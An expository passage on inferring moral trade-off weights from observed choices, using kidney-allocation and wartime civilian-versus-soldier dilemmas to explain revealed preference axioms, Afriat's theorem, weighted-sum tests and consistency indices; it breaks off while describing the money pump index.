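# Inferring moral trade-off weights from observed choices in safety-critical decisions

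## Choices, utility functions and moral weights

A trade-off weight is the amount of one good a person would give up for one more unit of another. When the goods are lives, years of life or freedom from injury, the weights are moral and affect how people ration organs, prioritize emergency room patients, set speed limits or drive a car. Few people could state their weights, so economists and decision theorists observe what people choose and compute which weights would have led to those choices.

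In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave online participants the same choice repeatedly over two weeks, asking which of two patients should receive a kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and had one elderly dependant, while Patient B would gain 20 years and had no dependants. The patients also differed in three other ways: A had waited five years for a kidney and B three, A could work 20 hours a week afterwards and B 40, and A was underweight while B was obese. Participants chose Patient A in 52.9% of answers and Patient B in 47.1%. This near-even split does not show directly how people weigh years of life against dependants, because any of the five features could have affected an answer.

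### From an option to a number

To analyse such a choice, a researcher writes each option as a bundle, a list of the quantities that might matter morally. If the list includes only years gained and dependants, Patient A becomes (10, 1) and Patient B becomes (20, 0). Drawing up the list is itself a moral decision, because a feature left off it cannot receive a weight. People disagree about which features belong on it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Almost all ruled out race, gender and religion without prompting, but they disagreed about dependants, criminal records and obesity.

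The feasible set contains the options a person could actually choose on one occasion. In the kidney case it has two members. A larger one comes from a war dilemma that Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, used to study compromise. Country A is certain to defeat country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die and almost no civilians. If A kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. In between, every four civilians sacrificed save about six soldiers. Write c for the millions of civilians spared and s for the millions of soldiers saved, and the feasible set is the line

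s = 6 − 1.5c, with c between 0 and 4.

If 3 million civilians are spared, only 1.5 million soldiers can be saved. Sparing 3 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers is therefore outside the feasible set, so we can't infer anything about people's moral weights from their not choosing it, even though many would like to.

A preference order ranks all the bundles a person can conceive of, feasible or not. The theory requires the order to be complete, meaning that for any two bundles the person finds one better or both equally good. The order must also be transitive, so a person who ranks x no lower than y, and y no lower than z, can't rank x below z. A utility function assigns each bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. The person chooses the feasible bundle with the highest number. Guzmán and colleagues call their moral version a rightness function because it ranks options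 by how right they feel.

Some moral rankings have no utility function. A person might always prefer the outcome that spares more civilians, however many soldiers die, and consider soldiers only to break ties. For this person, no finite number of soldiers is worth one civilian, and when the quantities vary continuously, no assignment of numbers to outcomes reproduces the ranking. Yet in the war dilemma this person would spare all 4 million civilians every time, as would someone who gave soldiers' lives no weight.

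### Constant weights and changing weights

An indifference curve joins all the bundles that a person finds equally good. Its slope is the trade-off weight, which is the rate at which the person could give up soldiers for small gains on the civilian side and find the result equally good. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution.

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, such as 2c + s. Its indifference curves are straight lines, and one civilian is worth two soldiers at every point. With a curved function such as √c + √s, one civilian is worth √(s/c) soldiers at the margin. This weight is high when few civilians and many soldiers are safe, and it falls as more civilians are spared. The three bundles below all give √c + √s the value 3, so a person with that function would find them equally good.

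| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Soldiers per civilian under 2c + s | Soldiers per civilian under √c + √s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The functions differ in which option they rank best. Substituting the war dilemma's line into the weighted sum gives 2c + 6 − 1.5c, or 6 + 0.5c. This rises with every civilian spared, so the best option is to spare all 4 million. If bombing were more effective, so that each civilian sacrificed saved three soldiers and 2 million civilian deaths would end the war, the sum would be 6 − c and the best option would be to spare none. A person with constant weights switches from sparing all the civilians to sparing none once each civilian sacrificed saves more than two soldiers, and never finds a middle option best except when the rate is exactly two.

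The curved function produces a compromise where the weight equals the exchange rate on offer, because at any other point a small shift along the line would increase utility. At 1.5 soldiers per civilian, √(s/c) = 1.5, which gives 1.6 million civilians spared and 3.6 million soldiers saved. At three soldiers per civilian, the figures are 0.5 million and 4.5 million. The share of soldiers saved rises from 60% to 75%, with no flip between extremes. "The weight of a civilian's life" is therefore a single number only for someone whose utility function is a weighted sum, and for anyone else it depends on the bundle at which it is measured.

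Curvature is plausible in the kidney case too. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent, and considered only whether a patient had any dependants, so only the first dependant added weight.

Weights can also depend on more than the two goods in question. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops criteria for triage in which the weight on each person's welfare depends on total welfare. It rejects the more permissive option of letting the weights depend on the entire distribution of welfare. Each distribution could then have its own weights, so the rule would hardly constrain how they vary. The same problem can arise whenever weights are inferred from choices, because a model that gives every choice its own weight can fit any set of choices.

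Only the order of the utility numbers is meaningful. Squaring √c + √s gives c + s + 2√(cs), which ranks every bundle the same way, so choices among outcomes that are certain can't distinguish the two functions. A utility of 9 is therefore not three times as good as a utility of 3. The trade-off weight is the ratio of the rate at which utility rises with c to the rate at which it rises with s. Rescaling the function multiplies both rates by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, which is why researchers report weights rather than utilities.

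### Judgments, hypothetical choices and acts

Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, which is a question about what is right. They could instead have asked whom participants would give it to, which is a hypothetical choice, or observed a transplant committee, whose decisions have real consequences. Writers on the subject often call all three "preferences" or "choices", but the answers can differ.

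Psychologists ask "Is it acceptable to…?" to elicit a moral judgment and "Would you…?" to elicit a hypothetical choice. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) compared the two in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* and found that choices were more utilitarian overall, meaning that they more often favoured the greater total benefit. Participants said they would do things they had judged morally unacceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both questions about ten moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers to "Would you…?" but not to "Is it acceptable to…?". The two questions therefore probably measure different things, so weights computed from one may not match weights computed from the other.

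People's acts can also differ from their stated moral judgments. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an experiment by McNamee in which participants met a distressed person whom they could help only by disrupting the study. In interviews afterwards, 72% said that helping was the right thing to do, but 57% had not helped, so at least 29% had not done what they said was right. The percentages fit the obvious reading, that these participants knew helping was right but did not help. They also fit an alternative that *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* suggests, that the participants judged it right not to help during the encounter and had changed their judgment by the interview.

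Guzmán and colleagues' theory distinguishes what people feel is right from what they do. They imagine a forager whose brother is sick and who feels it would be right to steal three of his neighbour's ten fish. How many he takes also depends on the risk of retribution and his own hunger. An observer who saw him take five and computed a moral weight from that would wrongly attribute the effect of his hunger to his moral judgement.

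None of these kinds of data is best in every respect. Judgments come closest to what a person thinks is right, and an experimenter who writes the scenario knows the feasible set exactly. But participants don't bear the consequences of their judgments, and those in Boerstler and colleagues' study had no personal stake in who got a kidney. Acts have real stakes, but they also reflect self-interest, fear, habit and haste, and the observer usually has to guess which options the person had, or thought they had.

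### Where the method came from

Economists devised the method of inferring preferences from choices to study shopping. In the 1930s the theory of demand rested on utility functions that nobody could measure, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded y, she reveals that she prefers x, so she should not buy y on another day when she can afford x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement from pairs of purchases to chains of them. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed the conditions under which a finite list of observed purchases fits a utility function, and in 1982 Hal Varian turned his result into a practical test.

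The same logic applies to the war dilemma, with lives in place of groceries and the number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed in place of relative prices. But it assumes that the person's ranking stays the same from the first choice to the last. Someone who reconsiders halfway through and changes her mind will look inconsistent, even though she did nothing irrational.

### Describing a weight and endorsing it

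If the answers showed that people trade one dependant for twelve years of life, that rate would describe how they choose, but whether a hospital ought to allocate kidneys by it is a separate question.

There is a decent case for using such weights in policy. Any rule a hospital uses to rank patients implies some weight, and an estimated, published weight is at least open to criticism. Keswani and colleagues report the argument that designers of automated systems have a duty to consult the people those systems will affect. They also list the practical hopes that a rule can handle many cases quickly and may help compensate for the limits of human attention and reasoning. Software already helps match kidney donors with patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate weights from people's answers and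 build them into the matching algorithm.

Freedman and colleagues do not want a real kidney exchange to use the weights they found. Their study was small and allowed only two values for features such as age, and they want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to be represented before that happens. Some of the problems with inferred weights come from respondents' errors, since people misread questions, get tired, and sometimes reverse their answers within days. Researchers can reduce these errors by repeating questions and keeping only the answers that stay the same.

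Measuring moral weights more accurately does not make them fair. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that counting dependants would be unfair to patients without children. Others worried that counting obesity would be unfair when it results from genes or poverty. Even if a population consistently favoured parents, a childless patient would still have grounds to complain. Pooling answers creates another problem, because a pooled weight may match hardly anyone's views. Freedman and colleagues estimated one set of scores from everyone's answers, but *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that those answers varied greatly. Boerstler and colleagues warn that pooling can also dilute minority opinions.

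Choice data may never capture some moral concerns. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants a decision rule that does not disproportionately harm protected groups. This concern is about the whole pattern of decisions, so the person cannot express it by choosing between two patients.

Inferring how a hospital should weigh a trade-off from how people weigh it requires a separate moral premise, such as a claim about whose views should count and which features must not be used in any rule. Revealed weights are useful evidence in that argument, especially about what the public would accept as legitimate, but they cannot supply the premise.

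### Three questions to ask of any set of choices

If one person makes several decisions like the one between the two patients, we can check whether a single utility function fits them all. Say she gives the kidney to Patient A, who would gain 10 years and has one dependant, over Patient B, who would gain 20 years and has none. Later she passes over a patient just like A for someone who would gain 18 years and has no dependants. Patient B would gain more years than this last patient and has the same number of dependants, so her first choice implies that A ranks above the 18-year patient. Her later choice ranks them the other way round, and no utility function that counts extra years as good can produce both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to chains of choices of any length, and Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which passing it guarantees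 that a utility function exists.

If her choices pass, we can look for weights that fit them. We assume she ranks patients by a weighted sum, years + w × dependants. Choosing A over B then means that 10 + w is at least 20, so a dependant is worth at least 10 years to her. If she would also choose a patient who would gain 25 years and has no dependants over one like A, a dependant is worth at most 15 years.

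Other weights also fit her choices. Every value from 10 to 15 fits, and so do many curved functions under which the first dependant counts for more than the second. Further choices could narrow the range. How much they narrow it depends on which pairs of patients she faces, and on what the researcher assumes about the shape of her utility function and her beliefs when she chose.

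## Testing whether one utility function fits the choices

The woman who gave the kidney to Patient A and later passed over a patient just like A made two choices that contradict each other. A larger set of choices can be inconsistent even if no two of them conflict, which is hard to notice by reading through the list. To find these inconsistencies, economists translate each choice into comparisons between bundles and check whether any of the comparisons form a cycle.

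### What one choice reveals

The comparisons are easiest to define for a shopper, because her budget and the prices determine what she could have bought. The war dilemma's line, s = 6 − 1.5c, has the same form when rewritten as 1.5c + s = 6. Sparing one more civilian means losing 1.5 more soldiers, so in the shopper's terms a civilian has a price of 1.5, a soldier has a price of 1, and the budget is 6 million.

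Suppose a researcher observes a person's choices on several occasions. Let pₜ be the prices on occasion t and xₜ the bundle of goods the person chose. The cost of any bundle x at those prices, written pₜ·x, is the sum of each good's quantity times its price.

- If pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ, the person could have had x and took xₜ. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to x, written xₜ R⁰ x.
- If pₜ·x < pₜ·xₜ, she could have had x with something left over, and so could have had more of every good than x contains. Then xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to x, written xₜ P⁰ x.
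- If a chain of direct relations leads from xₜ to x, then xₜ is indirectly revealed preferred to x. The symbol R covers chains of any length, including a single step.

The person from the previous section, whose utility function is √c + √s, chose to spare 1.6 million civilians and save 3.6 million soldiers when each civilian spared meant 1.5 fewer soldiers saved. When each civilian spared meant three fewer soldiers saved, she chose 0.5 million civilians and 4.5 million soldiers. At the first rate, her second bundle comes to 1.5 × 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.25, which is under the limit of 6, so she could have chosen it and strictly prefers the first bundle. At the second rate, the first bundle comes to 3 × 1.6 + 3.6 = 8.4, which is over the limit, so we can't tell from her second choice how she ranks the two.

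### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Each axiom forbids some kind of reversal.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If xₜ R⁰ xₛ and the two bundles differ, then not xₛ R⁰ xₜ | No two choices reveal opposite preferences |
| Strong | If xₜ R xₛ and the two bundles differ, then not xₛ R⁰ xₜ | No chain of choices among different bundles leads back to its start |
| Generalized (GARP) | If xₜ R xₛ, then not xₛ P⁰ xₜ | No chain leads back to its start with a strict preference in it |

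The weak axiom misses contradictions that appear only when three choices are compared. For example, a transport agency might have $2 million a year to prevent deaths on roads, at level crossings and in tunnels. The cost of preventing one death in each place changes from year to year.

| | Road | Crossing | Tunnel | Agency prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $2m | $1m | $3m | One road death |
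| Year 2 | $3m | $2m | $1m | One crossing death |
| Year 3 | $1m | $3m | $2m | One tunnel death |

In year 1 the agency could have prevented a crossing death for half its budget, so its choice reveals that it ranks a road death above a crossing death. In year 2 it ranks a crossing death above a tunnel death, and in year 3 a tunnel death above a road death. The three rankings form a cycle, but no two of the choices contradict each other. For example, preventing a road death in year 2 would have cost $3 million, more than the agency had, so its choice that year is consistent with its year 1 choice. The agency therefore satisfies the weak axiom but violates the other two.

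A pattern like this requires at least three goods, because with two goods and linear budgets, choices that satisfy the weak axiom never form a longer cycle. With more goods, choices can satisfy the weak axiom even if no single utility function fits them all. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that choices satisfying the axiom fit a model in which each pairwise choice has its own "local" utility function. Weights computed from such choices could change with the pair of cases being compared, so there may be no single set of weights for all cases.

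The strong axiom has the opposite fault, because it can classify choices between equally good options as inconsistent. Suppose a person values one civilian as much as two soldiers, and the exchange rate is also two soldiers per civilian. With 6 million soldiers at risk, (3, 0) and (2, 2) are equally good to her. If she picks the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, she violates the weak and strong axioms, though she maximized 2c + s both times. She satisfies GARP, because both bundles lie exactly on the limit 2c + s = 6, so neither choice reveals a strict preference.

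### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function that rises with every good will satisfy GARP. The harder question is whether choices that satisfy GARP always fit such a function. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which appeared in a journal in 1967, gave the answer for a finite list of purchases. In its modern form, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out, the theorem says that for finitely many choices from linear budgets these three statements are equivalent:

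1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every occasion, such that for every pair of occasions s and t, Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as every other bundle the person could have afforded on that occasion.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a weighted average of two bundles is always at least the same weighted average of their utilities. Each extra unit of a good then adds no more utility than the one before it.

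The inequalities in the second statement are the Afriat inequalities. Uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility that one more unit of budget would have added. The right-hand side is therefore a straight-line estimate of the utility of xₛ, starting from xₜ. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so the utility of xₛ can't exceed this estimate.

Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, we can write down a utility function at once. For any bundle x, work out the estimate from each occasion and take the lowest:

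U(x) = the minimum over t of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each estimate rises at a constant rate with every good, so the lowest of the estimates, U(x), is continuous, increasing and concave. At the chosen bundle xₛ, the estimate from occasion s is exactly Uₛ, and by the Afriat inequalities no other estimate is lower, so U(xₛ) = Uₛ. Any other bundle x that the person could have afforded on occasion s costs no more than xₛ, so pₛ·(x − xₛ) is zero or negative and the estimate from occasion s is at most Uₛ. U(x) is no higher than that estimate, so xₛ is at least as good as any other bundle the person could have afforded.

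For the two choices of the √c + √s person, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 0.75λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 2.4λ₂. Setting U₁ = 1, U₂ = 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them and gives a utility function equal to the smaller of 1.5c + s − 5 and 3c + s − 6. Under this function, a civilian is worth three soldiers until two-thirds of a million civilians are safe, and 1.5 soldiers after that. The function fits both choices, though on each line the chosen bundle ties for best with some of its neighbours, which the theorem permits. It differs from √c + √s, but as Andrews notes, many utility functions can fit the same finite list of choices.

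The inequalities also show why a cycle rules out a solution. Whenever xₜ R⁰ xₛ, the term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is zero or negative, so Uₛ can't exceed Uₜ. If the preference is strict, Uₛ must be smaller. For the transport agency this requires U₂ < U₁, U₃ < U₂ and U₁ < U₃, which would make U₁ smaller than itself. Dropping the concavity requirement wouldn't remove the contradiction, because any function that rises with every good and fits the choices must give a higher number to a bundle that is strictly revealed preferred.

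The absence of a cycle is also enough, though the reason is less obvious. If there is no cycle, we can rank the chosen bundles so that none ranks below a bundle it was revealed preferred to, and each ranks above any bundle it was strictly revealed preferred to. Only the order of utilities matters, so we can choose the gaps between them. On each occasion t, every bundle ranked above xₜ cost more than xₜ, and its inequality holds if λₜ is large enough. Every bundle that cost less than xₜ ranks below it, and its inequality holds if λₜ is small enough. Some λₜ meets both conditions if the gaps in utility shrink quickly enough towards the top of the ranking, which we can always arrange with finitely many bundles.

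The concavity in the third statement places no further restriction on the person's choices. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, give a short proof intended to show why. Suppose someone would rather keep one group entirely safe than divide the losses, and her utility function is c² + s², which isn't concave. When offered a complete line, she always picks the end that keeps more people safe. A person who maximizes c + s would be content with the same choices. Choices from complete lines therefore can't reveal the first person's dislike of compromise, and a concave function describes her choices equally well. The argument depends on the data being finite, since an infinite set of choices can satisfy GARP and fit only functions that are not concave.

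Because the theorem holds in both directions, choices that pass GARP can't fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. Andrews, who proposes using such theorems to evaluate the answers of large language models, makes this point and also stresses that passing guarantees little about the content of the preferences. For example, someone who consistently gave civilians' lives almost no weight would pass.

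### Finding a cycle by computer

Checking GARP takes three steps, and none of them requires a guess about the form of the utility function.

1. Build a table with a row and a column for each occasion. Enter 1 in row i, column j if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, and 0 otherwise. These are the direct relations.
2. Add the indirect relations. Take each occasion k in turn and go through every pair i and j. If row i has a 1 in column k and row k has a 1 in column j, enter 1 in row i, column j.
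3. Look for a strict reversal, which is a pair with a 1 in row i, column j and with pⱼ·xᵢ < pⱼ·xⱼ. If there is one, the choices violate GARP. If there is none, they satisfy it.

The second step is Warshall's algorithm, which Varian used in his 1982 version of the test. For the transport agency, the table begins with the rows 1 1 0, 0 1 1 and 1 0 1. Row 3 has a 1 in column 1 and row 1 has a 1 in column 2, so row 3 gets a 1 in column 2. Repeating this step with occasions 2 and 3 as the intermediate fills the two remaining gaps, so every entry is 1. The new entry in row 1, column 3 means that preventing a road death is indirectly revealed preferred to preventing a tunnel death. In year 3, however, the agency strictly reversed this preference when it paid $2 million to prevent a tunnel death although preventing a road death would have cost $1 million.

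The number of checks in the second step grows with the cube of the number of choices. The war dilemma has 21 scenarios, with one choice in each, so the step takes 21³ = 9,261 checks, which a computer completes almost instantly.

### Short menus and yes-or-no dilemmas

People making moral choices can rarely pick any point on a budget line. A transplant committee picks one patient from a few, and a driver either brakes or swerves. Even in the war dilemma, Guzmán and colleagues rounded the outcomes to whole millions and offered between two and seven at a time. When the options are limited like this, a researcher can't treat every bundle below the line as one the participant turned down.

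Guzmán and colleagues use three rules instead. First, a person who chooses an outcome finds it at least as right as every other available outcome. Second, if one outcome is better than another for one group and no worse for the other group, it is strictly more right. Third, these relations are transitive, so if A is more right than B and B is more right than C, then A is more right than C.

Two of their scenarios show how a contradiction arises. In one, 4 million soldiers are at risk and killing 3 million civilians would save them all. The menu is

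(3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 4).

In the other, 6 million soldiers are at risk and killing 2 million civilians would save them all. The menu is

(2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 6).

Suppose a participant picks (1, 2) from the first menu and (2, 0) from the second. The first menu offered (2, 1), which spares as many civilians as (2, 0) and saves more soldiers. So (1, 2) is at least as right as (2, 1), which is more right than (2, 0). The second menu offered (1, 3), which spares as many civilians as (1, 2) and saves more soldiers. So (2, 0) is at least as right as (1, 3), which is more right than (1, 2). A utility function u that rises with both goods would have to satisfy

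u(1, 2) ≥ u(2, 1) > u(2, 0) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2),

and no function can.

The contradiction is easy to miss because the participant never saw (1, 2) and (2, 0) on the same menu. By choosing (1, 2) over (2, 1), she accepted the deaths of a million civilians to save a million soldiers. But by choosing (2, 0) over (1, 3), she refused to accept the deaths of a million civilians to save 3 million soldiers. The price version of the test also reveals the contradiction. At the first scenario's rate of 4/3 soldiers per civilian, (1, 2) costs 3.33 and (2, 0) costs 2.67. At the second scenario's rate of three, (2, 0) costs 6 and (1, 2) costs 5. In each scenario, the bundle she chose cost more than the one she chose in the other scenario.

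For menus in general, the test uses a graph with a point for every outcome and two kinds of arrow. The first kind runs from each chosen outcome to the others on its menu. The second runs from each outcome to any outcome that is worse for someone and better for no one. The choices fit some increasing utility function exactly when no closed loop contains an arrow of the second kind. Warshall's algorithm can still find such loops, but the rows and columns of its table now stand for outcomes instead of occasions. According to the documentation of prefgraph, a software package for revealed preference tests, the use of such item-by-item searches on menus goes back to work by Marcel Richter in 1966. The 21 scenarios of the war dilemma involve only 29 different outcomes, so the table is small.

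The same search works for yes-or-no dilemmas, as long as some outcomes in one dilemma are clearly better than outcomes in another. Six of the war scenarios offer two options: spare 1 million civilians, or sacrifice them to save 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 million soldiers. Someone who would sacrifice the civilians to save 2 million soldiers but not to save 4 million has contradicted herself, because saving 4 million is better than saving 2 million for the same number of civilian deaths. Her six answers pass only if she refuses below some number of soldiers and accepts above it. If a researcher instead asks about one runaway trolley, one lifeboat and one kidney, no outcome in one dilemma is clearly better than an outcome in another, so no loop can form and any answers will pass.

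Short menus also remove the guarantee of concavity. Suppose a person chooses (4, 0) over (2, 3), and also chooses (0, 4) over (2, 3). The function c² + s² fits both choices, since its value is 16 at each chosen outcome and 13 at the rejected one. No increasing concave function fits them. Its value at both (4, 0) and (0, 4) would have to be at least its value at (2, 3), and therefore higher than its value at (2, 2). But (2, 2) is halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so a concave function can't have a lower value there than at both of those points.

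This matters for interpreting weights because concavity underlies the idea that a civilian's life counts for less, relative to a soldier's, when more civilians are already safe. A researcher can adopt that idea with complete lines without risk of misfitting the choices, but with menus it is a substantive claim about the person and can be false. Guzmán and colleagues consider the idea psychologically plausible for the war dilemma, but their three rules for short menus don't depend on it.

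### What the test takes for granted

The test has to assume something about the shape of the utility function. As Guzmán and colleagues point out, a person who finds all outcomes equally right could choose anything, so a constant function fits every possible set of answers. Assuming that more of each good is better rules out the constant function, but it also makes the test misjudge people who reject that assumption on principle. Someone might think that soldiers and civilians should suffer equal losses, and so prefer an outcome in which more soldiers die. Her choices could follow that principle perfectly and still contain a cycle under the rules above.

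Afriat's theorem also assumes that the budget is a straight line and that the researcher knows where it lies. If the first bombs did most to demoralize country B and later ones did little, the exchange rate would change as more bombs were dropped, and no single pair of prices would describe the options. The researcher could still list the available outcomes and search them for cycles, but a concave utility function would no longer be guaranteed if the feasible set curved the wrong way.

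The test assumes stable preferences, so Guzmán and colleagues looked for cycles separately within each version of their story. They expected participants to weigh lives differently if the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Andrews similarly recommends giving a language model one role for a whole batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

People don't value things in exactly the same way each time, even when nothing in the situation changes. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) had 33 people each make 108 choices from linear budgets while lying in a brain scanner. The goods were amounts of money in two accounts, one of which would pay out at random. None of the participants satisfied GARP, though they clearly understood the task and responded to prices. Kurtz-David and colleagues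 attribute much of the inconsistency to random variation in how the brain computes value. If they are right, a person with quite stable values who makes enough choices will eventually fail an exact test, so a pass or fail result is a poor summary of a long list of choices.

Finally, the researcher must describe the options as the person saw them. The woman in the kidney example contradicted herself only if years gained and dependants were all that mattered to her. If the patient she chose the second time had also waited ten years for a kidney, and she cares about waiting time, her two choices are consistent. But a researcher can make any set of choices look consistent by adding features. If every patient differs from every other in some feature that might matter, and the researcher doesn't say which direction is better, no two choices can be compared. A passing result therefore means little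 unless the researcher chose the features, and the direction in which each one counts, before looking at the choices.

### The stricter test for a weighted sum

Organ allocation software and many surveys of moral preferences describe a person by one fixed weight per feature. Satisfying GARP shows only that some increasing utility function fits the person's choices, so constant weights need a separate test.

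Take the weighted sum wc + s, in which a civilian is always worth w soldiers, and let r be the number of soldiers saved by each civilian sacrificed. Guzmán and colleagues prove that the flip between extremes described in the previous section comes where r passes w. Choices from complete lines therefore fit a weighted sum exactly when there is one number w such that

- r ≤ w wherever she spared all the civilians,
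- r ≥ w wherever she spared none,
- r = w wherever she compromised.

The √c + √s person fails. She compromised at 1.5 soldiers per civilian and again at three, and w can't equal both.

When she chooses from a menu, each option she rejects gives one inequality. If she chose (c₁, s₁) when (c₂, s₂) was available, then wc₁ + s₁ must be at least wc₂ + s₂. This sets a floor or a ceiling on w if the two options spare different numbers of civilians. The choices pass if the highest floor is no higher than the lowest ceiling. With more than two goods there are several weights, and linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, can determine whether one set of weights satisfies all the inequalities.

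A single answer can fail this test. One participant chose (1, 2) from the menu (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 4). Preferring it to (0, 4) requires w + 2 ≥ 4, so a civilian must be worth at least two soldiers, but preferring it to (3, 0) requires w + 2 ≥ 3w, so a civilian can be worth at most one. No constant weight explains the answer, although on its own it is consistent with GARP. Rounding widens the gap between these bounds, because at the scenario's exact exchange rate sparing 1 million civilians would leave about 2.67 million soldiers alive, and the menu offered only 2 million.

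Choices pass the linear test, meaning they fit a weighted sum with positive weights, exactly when no combination of swaps, with repetition allowed, would leave one group better off in total and neither worse off. The √c + √s person's choices fail. Where the rate is 1.5 soldiers per civilian, she could spare another half a million civilians and lose 0.75 million more soldiers. Where the rate is three, she could spare half a million fewer civilians and save 1.5 million more soldiers. Across the two wars, the same number of civilians would survive, along with 0.75 million more soldiers.

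Whether failing this test is a fault depends on what the choices are for. A transport agency that sets speed limits on hundreds of roads has reason to worry about failing, because it means the agency could rearrange its decisions to save more lives of one kind without losing any of another. A participant judging two imaginary wars doesn't have this reason to add up the lives across them. She may think that the strength of each additional civilian's claim to be saved depends on how many others are already safe in the same war, and nothing in GARP counts against that view.

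Answers to the six yes-or-no war scenarios can't distinguish these two people. Each scenario pairs the same million civilians with a different number of soldiers, so a constant weight also fits any answers that switch only once. If someone refuses to sacrifice the civilians for 2 million soldiers but agrees for 3 million or more, every w from two to three fits her answers. A researcher has to vary the number of civilians as well to learn whether her weight changes.

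## Measuring small violations and the difficulty of the test

A set of choices either passes GARP or fails it. A participant who answers 20 of the 21 war scenarios from one utility function and clicks the wrong option in the last can fail, and so will nearly everyone who answers at random. To tell these people apart, economists measure how far a set of choices is from passing. They also need to know how hard the test was to pass, because with some lists of questions almost any answers would pass.

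### Counting violations or counting consistent choices

The simplest measure is the number of violations, meaning pairs of outcomes that a participant's choices rank in contradictory ways. In simulations of the war dilemma, Guzmán and colleagues found that one participant could commit as many as 152 violations.

A single mistake can inflate the count of violations, because one wrong answer may complete many cycles at once. Guzmán and colleagues simulated people who were consistent except for one random slip. The median was one violation, but one in twenty had 23 or more. The count also tends to rise with the number of choices. The participants Kurtz-David and colleagues scanned made 108 choices each and had a median of 59 violations, while simulated random choosers had a median of about 4,569.

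Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 finding the largest set of mutually consistent choices. If a single answer was a slip, deleting it leaves 20 consistent answers, so the score is at least 20 out of 21 however many violations the slip caused. The transport agency scores two out of three, because any two of its choices are consistent. Its score doesn't show which year's choice was the mistake, since deleting any of the three would break the cycle. The Houtman–Maks index also ignores the size of a contradiction, so a choice that conflicts with the rest over one life counts as much as one that conflicts over a million.

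### Shrinking the budgets

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, the efficiency index for short, takes size into account. Choose a share e between 0 and 1, and count xₜ as revealed preferred to x only if

pₜ·x ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ.

At e = 1 this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, a rejected bundle has to be cheaper than the chosen one by a wider margin for the comparison to count, so fewer comparisons count and eventually no cycles remain. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the choices pass, whether or not they pass at the limit itself.

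The participant who contradicted herself in the previous section chose (1, 2) at prices (4/3, 1) and (2, 0) at prices (3, 1). The other bundle costs 2.67/3.33 = 0.8 of what she spent at the first prices and 5/6 at the second. The contradiction needs both comparisons, and the second no longer holds once e is below 5/6. Her efficiency index is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

With more choices, each cycle breaks at the link that needs the least shrinking, and the cycle that needs the most shrinking sets the index. One extreme choice can therefore determine the score for a whole list. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, describes Alice and Bob, who each make ten choices and each have two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows one set nine times out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8, though Alice is plainly more consistent.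 The Houtman–Maks index separates them, with nine consistent choices for Alice and five for Bob.

Varian's index allows a different share on each occasion and uses the shares closest to 1 that remove every cycle. The participant above can keep all of her first budget and just under 5/6 of her second, an average of about 0.92. A single bad choice then affects the score less, but the researcher must decide how to combine the shares. Polisson and Quah (2024) say in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that Varian's index and the Houtman–Maks index are also harder to compute than Afriat's. A computer can find Afriat's index by repeatedly testing GARP at one value of e and halving the range that remains.

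### The money pump

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. A trader who knew that two of a shopper's choices contradicted each other could buy each bundle at the prices where she chose the other one, and sell it to her at the prices where she chose it. In the example, the trader would buy (2, 0) for 2.67 and sell it to her for 6, then buy (1, 2) for 5 and sell it to her for 3.33. The trader would lose money on (1, 2) but gain 1.67 overall, which is about 18% of the 9.33 she spent.

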